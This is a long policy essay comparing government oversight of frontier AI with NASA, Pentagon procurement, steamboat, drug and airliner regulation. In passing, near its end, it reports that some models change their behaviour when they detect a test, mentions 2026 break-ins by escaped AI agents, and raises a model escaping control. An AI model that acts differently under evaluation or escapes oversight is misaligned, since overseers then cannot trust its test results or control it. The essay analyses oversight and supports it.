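Rocketry, like frontier AI, started outside government. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in Massachusetts in 1926, and by the early 1930s a society of amateurs was firing its own near Berlin. The German army caught up by recruiting one of its members, Wernher von Braun, in 1932. Recruiting him was fairly easy because nobody was offering rocket engineers a better job, whereas a government that wants AI engineers has to bid against companies that pay far more.

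After the war the US Army brought von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues to America and eventually settled them at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. They designed missiles and built the first ones themselves, then handed production to Chrysler. The Air Force had no such team, so when it started a crash programme for an intercontinental missile in 1954, it hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do the systems engineering and direct the other contractors' technical work.

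Both services got missiles that worked, so it seems a government without expertise can hire it. But Ramo-Wooldridge was directing the technical work of companies it might later compete with. The Air Force tried to address this conflict of interest by barring the firm from making hardware for the missiles it supervised. The other contractors still complained, Congress took an interest, and in 1960 a new non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, took over much of the work. Licensed private overseers of AI would raise the same worry, and a non-profit adviser with no products to sell may be part of the answer there too.

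NASA inherited von Braun's group in 1960. By the mid-1980s, his old centre in Alabama was responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and NASA knew that hot gas had damaged rings on earlier flights. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold forecast for the next morning, because cold rubber is slow to seal a gap. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

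The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, collected estimates of the chance that a shuttle flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

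NASA had what an informed buyer is supposed to have: good engineers, the contractor's data and the power to refuse to fly. Its officials used that position to persuade the contractor, Thiokol, to abandon its caution. Thiokol's engineers had the knowledge that could have saved the Challenger crew, but the people who decided had a launch schedule to keep, and hiring experts would not by itself have removed that pressure.

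More recently, NASA has bought flights on spacecraft that private companies own. In 2006 it began paying companies to develop cargo craft for the space station, and the companies also put in their own money. In 2014 it awarded SpaceX and Boeing fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts. The companies can sell flights to others, while NASA sets the safety requirements and decides whether its astronauts will board.

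In 2024 NASA decided that two astronauts would not return to Earth on Boeing's Starliner, which had carried them to the space station. Several of its thrusters had failed on the way, and it was leaking helium. Boeing argued that the craft could bring them home safely, but NASA's engineers doubted its explanation of the thruster failures. The agency sent Starliner back empty and booked the pair on a SpaceX craft. Starliner landed without trouble, so the astronauts might well have been fine in it. Still, NASA had been able to judge a private company's safety case for itself, and it had another company to turn to when it rejected that case.

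NASA did this without designing the vehicle or paying its full cost, which counts against the idea that a state understands only what it builds. A sceptic could answer that the agency relied on what its staff had learned from half a century of building spacecraft at public expense, and that there is no equivalent in AI.

### How much the government spends on AI

| Spending | Period | Cost at the time | Rough cost in today's money |
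|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2 billion | Under $50 billion |
| Apollo moon programme | 1960–1973 | $26 billion | Over $300 billion |
| Planned investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | 2026 | $725 billion | $725 billion |
| Upper limit of four Pentagon AI contracts together | From July 2025 | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |

The $725 billion figure for the four companies comes from a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results. It overstates spending on frontier AI because it includes data centres and chips for the companies' other business. The economy is also much larger now than it was during Apollo, but $725 billion is still a little over 2% of annual US output. Apollo's total cost was about 3% of one year's output in the mid-1960s, and the government spread it over 13 years.

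Governments build few AI models themselves. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies around the world produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. The US government does fund AI research. In November 2025, an executive order directed the Energy Department to build the Genesis Mission, a platform for scientific AI based on the national laboratories' computers and data. But its purpose is scientific discovery, and the staff it trains may not learn to question a company about a commercial model.

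Most of what the government learns about frontier models by spending money therefore comes from buying them. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Together the contracts total about a thousandth of the sum in the table's third row.

### What the contracts give

*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's article for defence lawyers, describes a 2006 report by congressional auditors on weapons the armed services had already bought, including the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport. The Army and the Air Force had failed to secure rights to some of the technical data, so they had trouble changing how they maintained the equipment. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its contracting officers avoid the same mistake with AI by obtaining the rights needed to use, repair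 and upgrade the systems.

The July 2025 contracts were secret until a lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release some of the documents. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 released pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept has a separate copyright suit against OpenAI, but its account of the contract terms is based on the government's documents.

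The contracts give the Pentagon more than a software licence would. The companies provide their best language models and brief officials on how the models perform and where the technology is going. Their engineers and policy staff also join tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis. In return, the Pentagon can give the companies test data and briefings on military threats. An official with some technical background who attended all of the companies' briefings and the exercises might start to acquire interactional expertise.

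The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, which, according to the contracts, will help the department "to avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said companies' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and tended to stress risks that suited the companies, such as an arms race. She wants independent assessments.

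Khlaaf's objection is a good one, but the briefings still have some value. Rickover's engineers also got most of their information from contractors, but they could test it against their own training and what they saw on the factory floor. The AI contracts reverse his arrangement. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI places engineers with military units to help them use its models. The released pages do not show the Pentagon placing engineers inside OpenAI, although the redactions may hide some inspection rights.

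Civilian agencies get less. They had been paying $1 per user for Anthropic's Claude, and Google was charging $0.47 per agency for Gemini, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). On 27 October the General Services Administration, which negotiates such deals for the government, agreed to usage-based pricing for Claude at a 40% discount. Analysts at the research firm Gartner warned that costs under such pricing were hard to predict because sellers do not explain clearly how they count usage. Agencies that pay $1 per user and have trouble checking their bills are in no position to ask for a company's unpublished test results.

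Using a model every day does teach people something about it, and many officials now do. More than 1.7 million of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million staff had opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within nine months, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. But someone who knows AI only from the office could easily underestimate what a frontier model can do. One official told DefenseScoop in September that the platform could not run agents. The same official pays for Claude at home and uses it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems.

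### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons tested what a government can gain from its right to stop buying. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that the company's models were a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove them from its systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

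Later that month Judge Rita Lin, in California, remarked that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude". In practice, stopping was slow. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

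Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. He is probably right, and NASA's experience with Starliner supports his view. He also said that military users preferred the replacements, but he had a strong incentive to say so, and Toh and Mullins were still unsure in late October whether the new models were adequate.

The lawsuits produced some evidence about how well the Pentagon understood what it had bought. On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her finding that the department's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology works. She wrote that Anthropic could easily have corrected it if given the chance. The government had argued that the company might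 keep hidden access to its models after delivering them to national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found Anthropic had no such access.

The Pentagon had been paying Anthropic for months and ran its models on classified networks, yet it got a basic fact about them wrong. This seems to count against the idea that buying a technology brings understanding of it. But Lin also found that the officials wanted to make an example of the company, so they may not have tried very hard to get the technical details right. The Pentagon may also employ engineers who knew the correct information but whom nobody consulted.

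A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers manipulation of a product by any person, whereas the law in Lin's case requires an adversary. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority accepted a more sophisticated worry, that Anthropic can train its restrictions into Claude, so a defence system that depends on the model might refuse to act at a critical moment. The dissenting judge thought Congress meant the law for foreign saboteurs, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October.

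The Pentagon understood that a developer can shape a model's behavior in ways a buyer may discover only when the model does something unexpected. Changing suppliers does not solve this problem. Lin described Claude as no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The designation also failed to make Anthropic give up its restrictions. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. But Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, about 400 times the most its Pentagon contract could have paid. Civilian agencies were meanwhile buying more from Anthropic, which weakened any pressure from the Pentagon. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that, by the company's count, about 500 federal, state and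 local bodies were using Claude by late October.

Other sellers have turned down the Pentagon's terms with less conflict. Google chose not to seek more work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, after more than 3,000 of its employees objected. OpenAI says it rejected a draft clause that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A Pentagon lawyer first confirmed that this clause was in the contract and then withdrew the statement, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. The Pentagon's uncertainty about its own contract suggests that it is not yet able to check what a developer says about a model.

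### Could there be a Rickover of AI?

Others besides Buchanan have looked for a Rickover. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* criticises the US Navy for having no single officer responsible for putting AI to use. It calls for the chief of naval operations to appoint one with an extensive technical background and authority over the programme's structure, training and staff.

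An agency that oversees AI could copy much of what Rickover did, such as making new staff study for a year and keeping them for a long time. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Rickover told Congress that "transients" could not do complex jobs well. His view counts against preventing regulatory capture by reassigning supervisors to a different company every five years. "Transients" was also a fair description of the federal government's AI staff by 2025, when many of the people hired under Biden had already left.

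His power over companies would be much harder to copy. Westinghouse could not sell naval reactors to anyone else, and by law the American government at first owned all reactor fuel, so the contractor had little choice when his officers asked for something. An agency with a $200 million AI contract cannot insist on having its own engineer sit with the company's staff while they train a model. A law could require this, as the draft SAFE AI Act would, but the agency's power would then come from legislation, and it would not need to be a customer.

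A Rickover of AI would also probably care most about getting AI into service. Rickover himself wanted submarines, and safety mattered to him partly because he would have lost them if the reactors had been unsafe. An overseer has to be willing to delay a model that their own government badly wants, and someone whose career depends on adopting AI quickly may not be the best person to do that.

### Building frontier AI with public money

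If buying gives too little insight, the government could build models itself. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies seven safety features that would make it less dangerous for the US government to take direct control of developing such systems.

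A public programme would put officials closer to the training of frontier models than any contract has so far. But the original Manhattan Project hired companies for most of its industrial work, and an AI version would probably have to hire the existing developers because they have the staff. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' round table thought the comparison hides the central fact that the government is not AI's main builder and cannot manage it through secrecy and direct control.

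A public AI programme could repeat the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a model, and believed it was in a race with China, would be under great pressure to find the model safe. It would be judging its own product, as developers do now. The programme would therefore need a separate regulator from the start, with its own experts. Castle Bravo also suggests that a government can own the laboratory and employ the best people, and still be surprised by what it has made.

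A cheaper option would be a public laboratory that trains models well below the frontier. Its staff would learn how training goes wrong and how much a model's results depend on elicitation, and they could use that knowledge when they visited a company. They would still need access to the latest models to learn how they differ from the laboratory's own. This would be closer to Rickover's reactor school than to the Manhattan Project, and I think the history supports the school more strongly.

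### Money, staff and the right to refuse

Of the three things a paying government can have, money does the least to explain how well the government understands the technology. The Commission was already paying when the first zirconium contract failed, and the military services bought aircraft without getting all the data they needed to maintain them. The Pentagon's AI contracts have paid for briefings but, as far as the released documents show, not for inspectors.

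Technical staff made the biggest difference to what officials knew. Rickover's engineers could tell when a contractor was struggling, and NASA's could find the weak point in Boeing's explanation. The Air Force managed with hired experts, but then had to worry about whether they were serving its interests or someone else's.

The government's right to refuse gave companies a reason to answer its engineers' questions. That right is worth much less to a buyer with no alternative supplier, as the Pentagon discovered, and it does not help if the officials who hold it want to go ahead, as NASA did when it launched Challenger. Money mattered mainly because it paid for the engineers and gave the government the right to refuse as a customer. In principle, a government could get both without buying the technology, by hiring engineers with public funds and giving them legal powers over the companies.

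These cases support that conclusion only to a limited extent. Nearly all the engineers who did the questioning well, in Rickover's office and at NASA, had learned their trade on government-funded programmes, so the cases do not show whether officials could become as good at questioning the makers of a technology that had always belonged to private companies.

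## How governments learned to regulate steamboats, medicines and aircraft

Private companies built the first American steamboats, and private companies have developed most of the medicines and airliners on sale today. The federal government learned to regulate all three, so a state can oversee a dangerous technology that it did not create. But officials usually learned after a disaster, and with steamboats they took almost thirty years. Airliners are the least clear example, because public money paid for much of the early research on aerodynamics and jet engines.

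### Steamboats

A steamboat boiler explosion could kill dozens of passengers at once. By 1838 such explosions had killed more than two thousand Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*.

In May 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, they had hardly any information about boilers, and the proposal died. A ban might have missed the greater danger. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that in the years before 1832 low-pressure boilers injured more people than high-pressure ones did.

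In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to run experiments. Historians generally count this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry outside the city.

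Steamboat engineers knew that boilers tended to explode when the water was low, but not why. Low water was dangerous because it left metal exposed to the fire, which weakened it. Bache's team showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They also disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded.

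The government paid for research on steamboats but not for the boats themselves. Bache's team needed time, money and permission to destroy boilers, and few boat owners had a reason to pay for that. The team could do this research without being better at building engines than the mechanics on the Mississippi.

Very little of this knowledge reached people on the rivers at first. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety regulation soon afterwards. The law required two boiler inspections a year but did not specify what the inspector should check. The inspector's only pay for the job was $5 per inspection from the owner, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. An AI auditor paid by the developer would face a similar temptation.

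The 1838 law also made it easier to sue, because courts would treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Congress had trouble agreeing on anything stronger because owners objected, people still disagreed about what caused explosions, and many politicians doubted that the Constitution let Congress interfere with private property in this way (*Gently Down the Stream*, 2002).

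In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from Bache's findings in a report with a print run of 10,000. Three years later Congress created the Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors the government paid. Once a year an inspector had to fill each passenger boat's boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the normal working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. An inspector could run this test without knowing how to design a boiler. The inspectors could also order repairs at any time and license the boats' engineers.

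The figures below cover boiler explosions on the Mississippi and the other western rivers. They come from adding up the yearly estimates that Langlois and colleagues published. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Deaths | Person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, mostly before the first law | About 940 | 3.5 billion | 265 |
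| 1839–1852, under the first law | About 1,560 | 16.9 billion | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | About 580 | 20.8 billion | 28 |

The steamboat death rate fell by about two-thirds after 1838, but the law passed that year probably had little to do with it. Three economists examined how the explosion rate varied with time, the age of the boats and how crowded they were, then looked for a shift when each law took effect. They found no shift after the 1838 law. Boats had been getting safer since the 1820s as mechanics improved the machinery.

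They did find a shift after 1852, when explosions per mile were about 65% lower than the other factors they considered would predict, although the gap narrowed towards 1860. They could not rule out other causes, because a new pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while a boat was docked had spread just before the law passed. They suggest that the government's research may have saved more lives than its rules, but their figures do not test that idea, and few people on the rivers had read the research before 1849.

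The inspectors' knowledge had limits too. Laboratory experts could be right about steam and still misjudge what a crew would accept. When the Treasury introduced the Evans safety guard, working engineers resisted it so strongly that *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats it as a failure of scientific technology.

Between the end of Bache's experiments and the start of the new inspections, boiler explosions killed nearly 2,000 people on the western rivers. The government already had the research, so most of the delay came from politics and slow communication.

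### Medicines

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a toxic relative of antifreeze, to make a liquid that children could swallow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Those six gallons killed 107 people by the FDA's count. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical journal article, gives 105.

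The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing alcohol. A bill to strengthen the law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) says that legislators had settled most of their arguments over the bill by 1937, and that the deaths hastened its passage. From 1938 a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but it could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

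In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. As a student in Chicago she had helped study the poisonous Elixir Sulfanilamide. She thought Merrell's evidence was thin and asked for more. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60-day review period started again.

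Early in 1961 Kelsey read in a British medical journal that some people who had taken thalidomide for a long time had nerve damage. She asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, while the company complained about her to her superiors. That November doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe malformations in newborn babies. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA identified 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors in what it called a trial.

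Kelsey knew what evidence a company should have that a drug is safe, and she could see that Merrell did not have it for thalidomide, though neither she nor Merrell knew that the drug caused malformations. Her knowledge of the evidence required is an example of interactional expertise, and the law made it effective by letting her delay the sale until she got an answer.

### Making the company prove it

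In 1962 Congress stopped new drugs from being approved automatically after 60 days. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, using what the law calls "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

A company now first tests a drug on animals, then sends the FDA its plan for human trials before starting them. It tries the drug on small groups to learn how the body handles it and what dose to use, then runs larger trials. In a controlled trial, researchers divide patients into two groups at random, so that the groups should differ only in their treatment. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 patients recover with the drug and 200 out of 1,000 with a dummy pill. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million trials.

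An FDA statistician can check that calculation without knowing how to make the drug. The agency's staff can also reanalyse the patients' records and inspect the hospitals that took part. The company still knows more about its drug than the government does, but it has to turn that knowledge into evidence outsiders can judge. Anderljung and his co-author had this arrangement in mind when they proposed making AI developers prove that their riskiest models were safe.

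After the 1962 rule required companies to show that their drugs worked, expert panels reviewed the drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Of about 3,400 products, the FDA eventually judged more than 1,000 ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the rule had cut the number of new drugs reaching patients by more than half and had done more harm than good. Other economists replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962.

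Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval, and can add warnings or press for a drug's withdrawal.

### Who pays the reviewers

By the early 1990s the FDA often took two years or more to review a drug, and companies and patients complained. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies for reviews. The agency hired more reviewers, promised to meet deadlines, and cut the usual time to about a year. A company now pays more than $4 million for a full application, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the agency's human drug programme. Congress renews the law every five years, after the agency negotiates its targets with the industry.

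A drug company pays the FDA's review fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, and it cannot take its application to a more lenient agency. The fee is therefore much less likely to bias the review than the one a steamboat owner paid in 1838, or the one an AI developer would pay an auditor it chose. The industry influences the FDA mainly through their negotiations and the review deadlines.

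The best-known evidence of harm concerns the deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues compared drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the analysis, and few drugs were withdrawn. If the finding is right, reviewers who were running out of time approved some drugs they should have reviewed for longer. The finding does not show that they favoured companies because the companies were paying.

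In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, even though none of the agency's 11 outside advisers had voted that the main trial was adequate evidence that the drug worked. A congressional investigation criticised how FDA staff had collaborated with Biogen, which raises the question of whether the agency was too close to the company. Fees from drug companies may have encouraged the collaboration, but so may pressure from patients who had no other treatment.

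Deadlines could cause more trouble than fees in AI oversight. The FDA's target for reviewing most new drugs is at least ten months, while the White House order of June 2026 gives federal testers up to 30 days with a model. If Congress let those testers block a release but kept the 30-day limit, the testers would have to make a harder judgement than the FDA's in about a tenth of the time.

### Aircraft

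The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new airliner design, but it does not have enough engineers to check every part. So it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who examine their own company's designs on the government's behalf. Most other countries do the same.

For a long time this appeared to work very well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) noted that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. The FAA had asked for the review, by experts from nine countries and the European Union, to find out what had gone wrong with the 737 MAX.

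Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To correct for this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

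The international team concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for checking the software were good enough. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of important parts of the aircraft. The team thought the FAA could still safely delegate a lot of work if its own staff stayed closely involved.

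A year later, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) described how the FAA had come to know so little, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee's investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

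In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because they feared calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

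Some of Boeing's delegated employees had worried about the software, and one asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set it off. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The investigators also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, and they called the result regulatory capture.

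Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's main findings have other support. The international team, which included FAA employees who had not worked on the 737 MAX, also reported signs of undue pressure and a regulator that did not understand the software.

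Boeing and the FAA maintained that the aircraft had met the regulations. The international team's chairman, Christopher Hart, pointed out that meeting them does not guarantee safety, because written standards cannot cover every way that complex systems might interact. FAA rules also let a manufacturer treat a modified aircraft as a set of separate changes to an old one, in this case the original 737 from 1967. The team thought this approach worked for individual changes but could miss their combined effect.

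### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation, which lets aircraft manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf, but tightened the rules. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new person a manufacturer selects for this role, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020). The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* says the Act also bans undue pressure on these employees and repeals two 2018 provisions that directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

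Manufacturers must also give staff a confidential way to report dangers, according to *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability* from Senator Cantwell's office. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that Congress authorised more than $75 million for the FAA's technical workforce and ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture.

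The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes a rule that the FAA may no longer delegate the certification of a "novel or unusual design feature" in a critical component. It is doubtful that this rule alone would have caught MCAS, because the FAA has to know that a feature is novel before it can refuse to delegate it, and Boeing had presented MCAS as part of an existing system. Kwon and Casper found a similar circular problem in the rules for AI models that companies use only internally.

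The independent review, published in February 2024, concluded that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against delegated employees, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, so it is weak evidence about the new certification rules, but it suggests the company's safety problems went beyond MCAS.

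### How frontier AI compares

| | Steamboats | Medicines | Airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of change | Basic engine design settled by about 1840 | An approved drug stays the same | A design lasts for decades, with many modifications | New models every few months |
| Visibility of failures | Explosions, mostly at or near docks | Injuries that doctors may not connect with the drug | Crashes that investigators can usually reconstruct | Misuse and internal incidents that outsiders may never see |
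| Accepted tests | Yearly water-pressure test | Controlled trials | Detailed standards, weaker on how software systems interact | Few that experts agree on |
| Number of firms | Hundreds of mostly small owners | Hundreds of companies | Boeing and Airbus make most large jets | About five at the frontier in the United States |

Frontier AI has most in common with airliners. In both industries, a handful of large companies know far more than the regulator, compete hard with one another, and repeatedly modify complicated software. The FAA had engineers, legal powers and decades of experience, and it still missed a dangerous change because nobody told the right officials. An AI regulator would start with fewer engineers, weaker legal powers and less experience. It would need to hear about changes during development, and the people who reported them would need protection from their employers. Government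 supervisors or outside evaluators inside the company could help if the company did not control their careers, as Boeing controlled the careers of employees who did delegated work for the FAA.

But airliners change more slowly than AI models. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012 and got its certificate in March 2017, and an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period. Investigators can also recover a crashed aircraft's flight recorders and work out what happened. If someone used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, investigators might never find out that a chatbot was involved, or which model was used.

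The drug system best addresses the government's lack of knowledge, because it makes the company produce the evidence. This approach fits some AI risks quite well. Officials could require a developer to show how often its safeguards stop outside testers from getting help with a nerve agent, and then check the result. But a drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug as instructed, while the worst harms from AI would come from people who misuse a model or from a model that escapes control. Nobody could safely reproduce such harms in a trial, for example by letting participants start an epidemic. Rost also reports that some recent models change their behaviour when they detect a test, which a drug does not do.

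Like steamboat builders in the 1820s, today's AI developers cannot fully explain why their technology fails. The Franklin Institute's work suggests that governments should pay for research on these failures now, before they know what rules they want. The Institute's findings from 1836 were still useful in 1852 because boiler designs changed little for decades, but research on today's models may become outdated sooner.

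Leaded petrol shows what can happen when a government leaves such research to the industry. American companies began selling it in 1923, and several workers who made the additive soon died of lead poisoning. In 1926 a federal committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further studies, which Congress did not fund. For about forty years, industry-funded scientists did most of the research on whether the fuel harmed the public. The government began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s. Lead did its damage slowly and out of sight, so no single disaster forced Congress to act, as the *Moselle* and the elixir had.

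Some AI failures have been easier to see, such as the break-ins by escaped AI agents in 2026. Legislators could treat those incidents as a problem with a few companies' test environments, or as a reason to give a regulator broader powers before something worse happens. Kelsey could delay thalidomide because Congress had broadened her agency's powers in 1938, after a disaster with a different drug.

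## What it takes to judge whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold

Frances Kelsey could delay thalidomide's approval because pharmacologists broadly agreed on what a company should know about a drug before selling it. Scientists have no such agreement about frontier AI models. To decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, someone has to define the harm, choose a test that can safely stand in for it, get a version of the model with its safeguards reduced, and elicit its best performance. They then have to compare the result with what people can do and estimate the danger in the real world. Developers, governments and outside scientists each have part of the knowledge needed.

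| Step | Knowledge needed | Who has most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Say what the harm is | How attackers, diseases and weapons do damage, and how much risk the public will accept | Governments on secret threats and public risk; outside scientists on disease |
| Choose a measurable stand-in | Which parts of the task are hard, and how to imitate them safely | Outside scientists and government specialists; for nuclear weapons, governments alone |
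| Get the model with safeguards reduced | Which versions exist and what protections each one has | Developers |
| Elicit its best performance | Which tools, instructions and computing budget suit the model | Developers, followed by specialist testers in and out of government |
| Compare it with people | How long experts take, and how often beginners succeed | Outside professionals and scientists |
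| Infer the real-world risk | How good real defences are, who might attack, and how people use the model | Governments on adversaries and defences; developers on users |

### Naming the harm and choosing a test

A threshold for cyberattack capability has to specify how large the target company is, whether anyone is watching its network, and how often the attack must succeed. Security specialists can describe the options, but choosing among them is a political decision.

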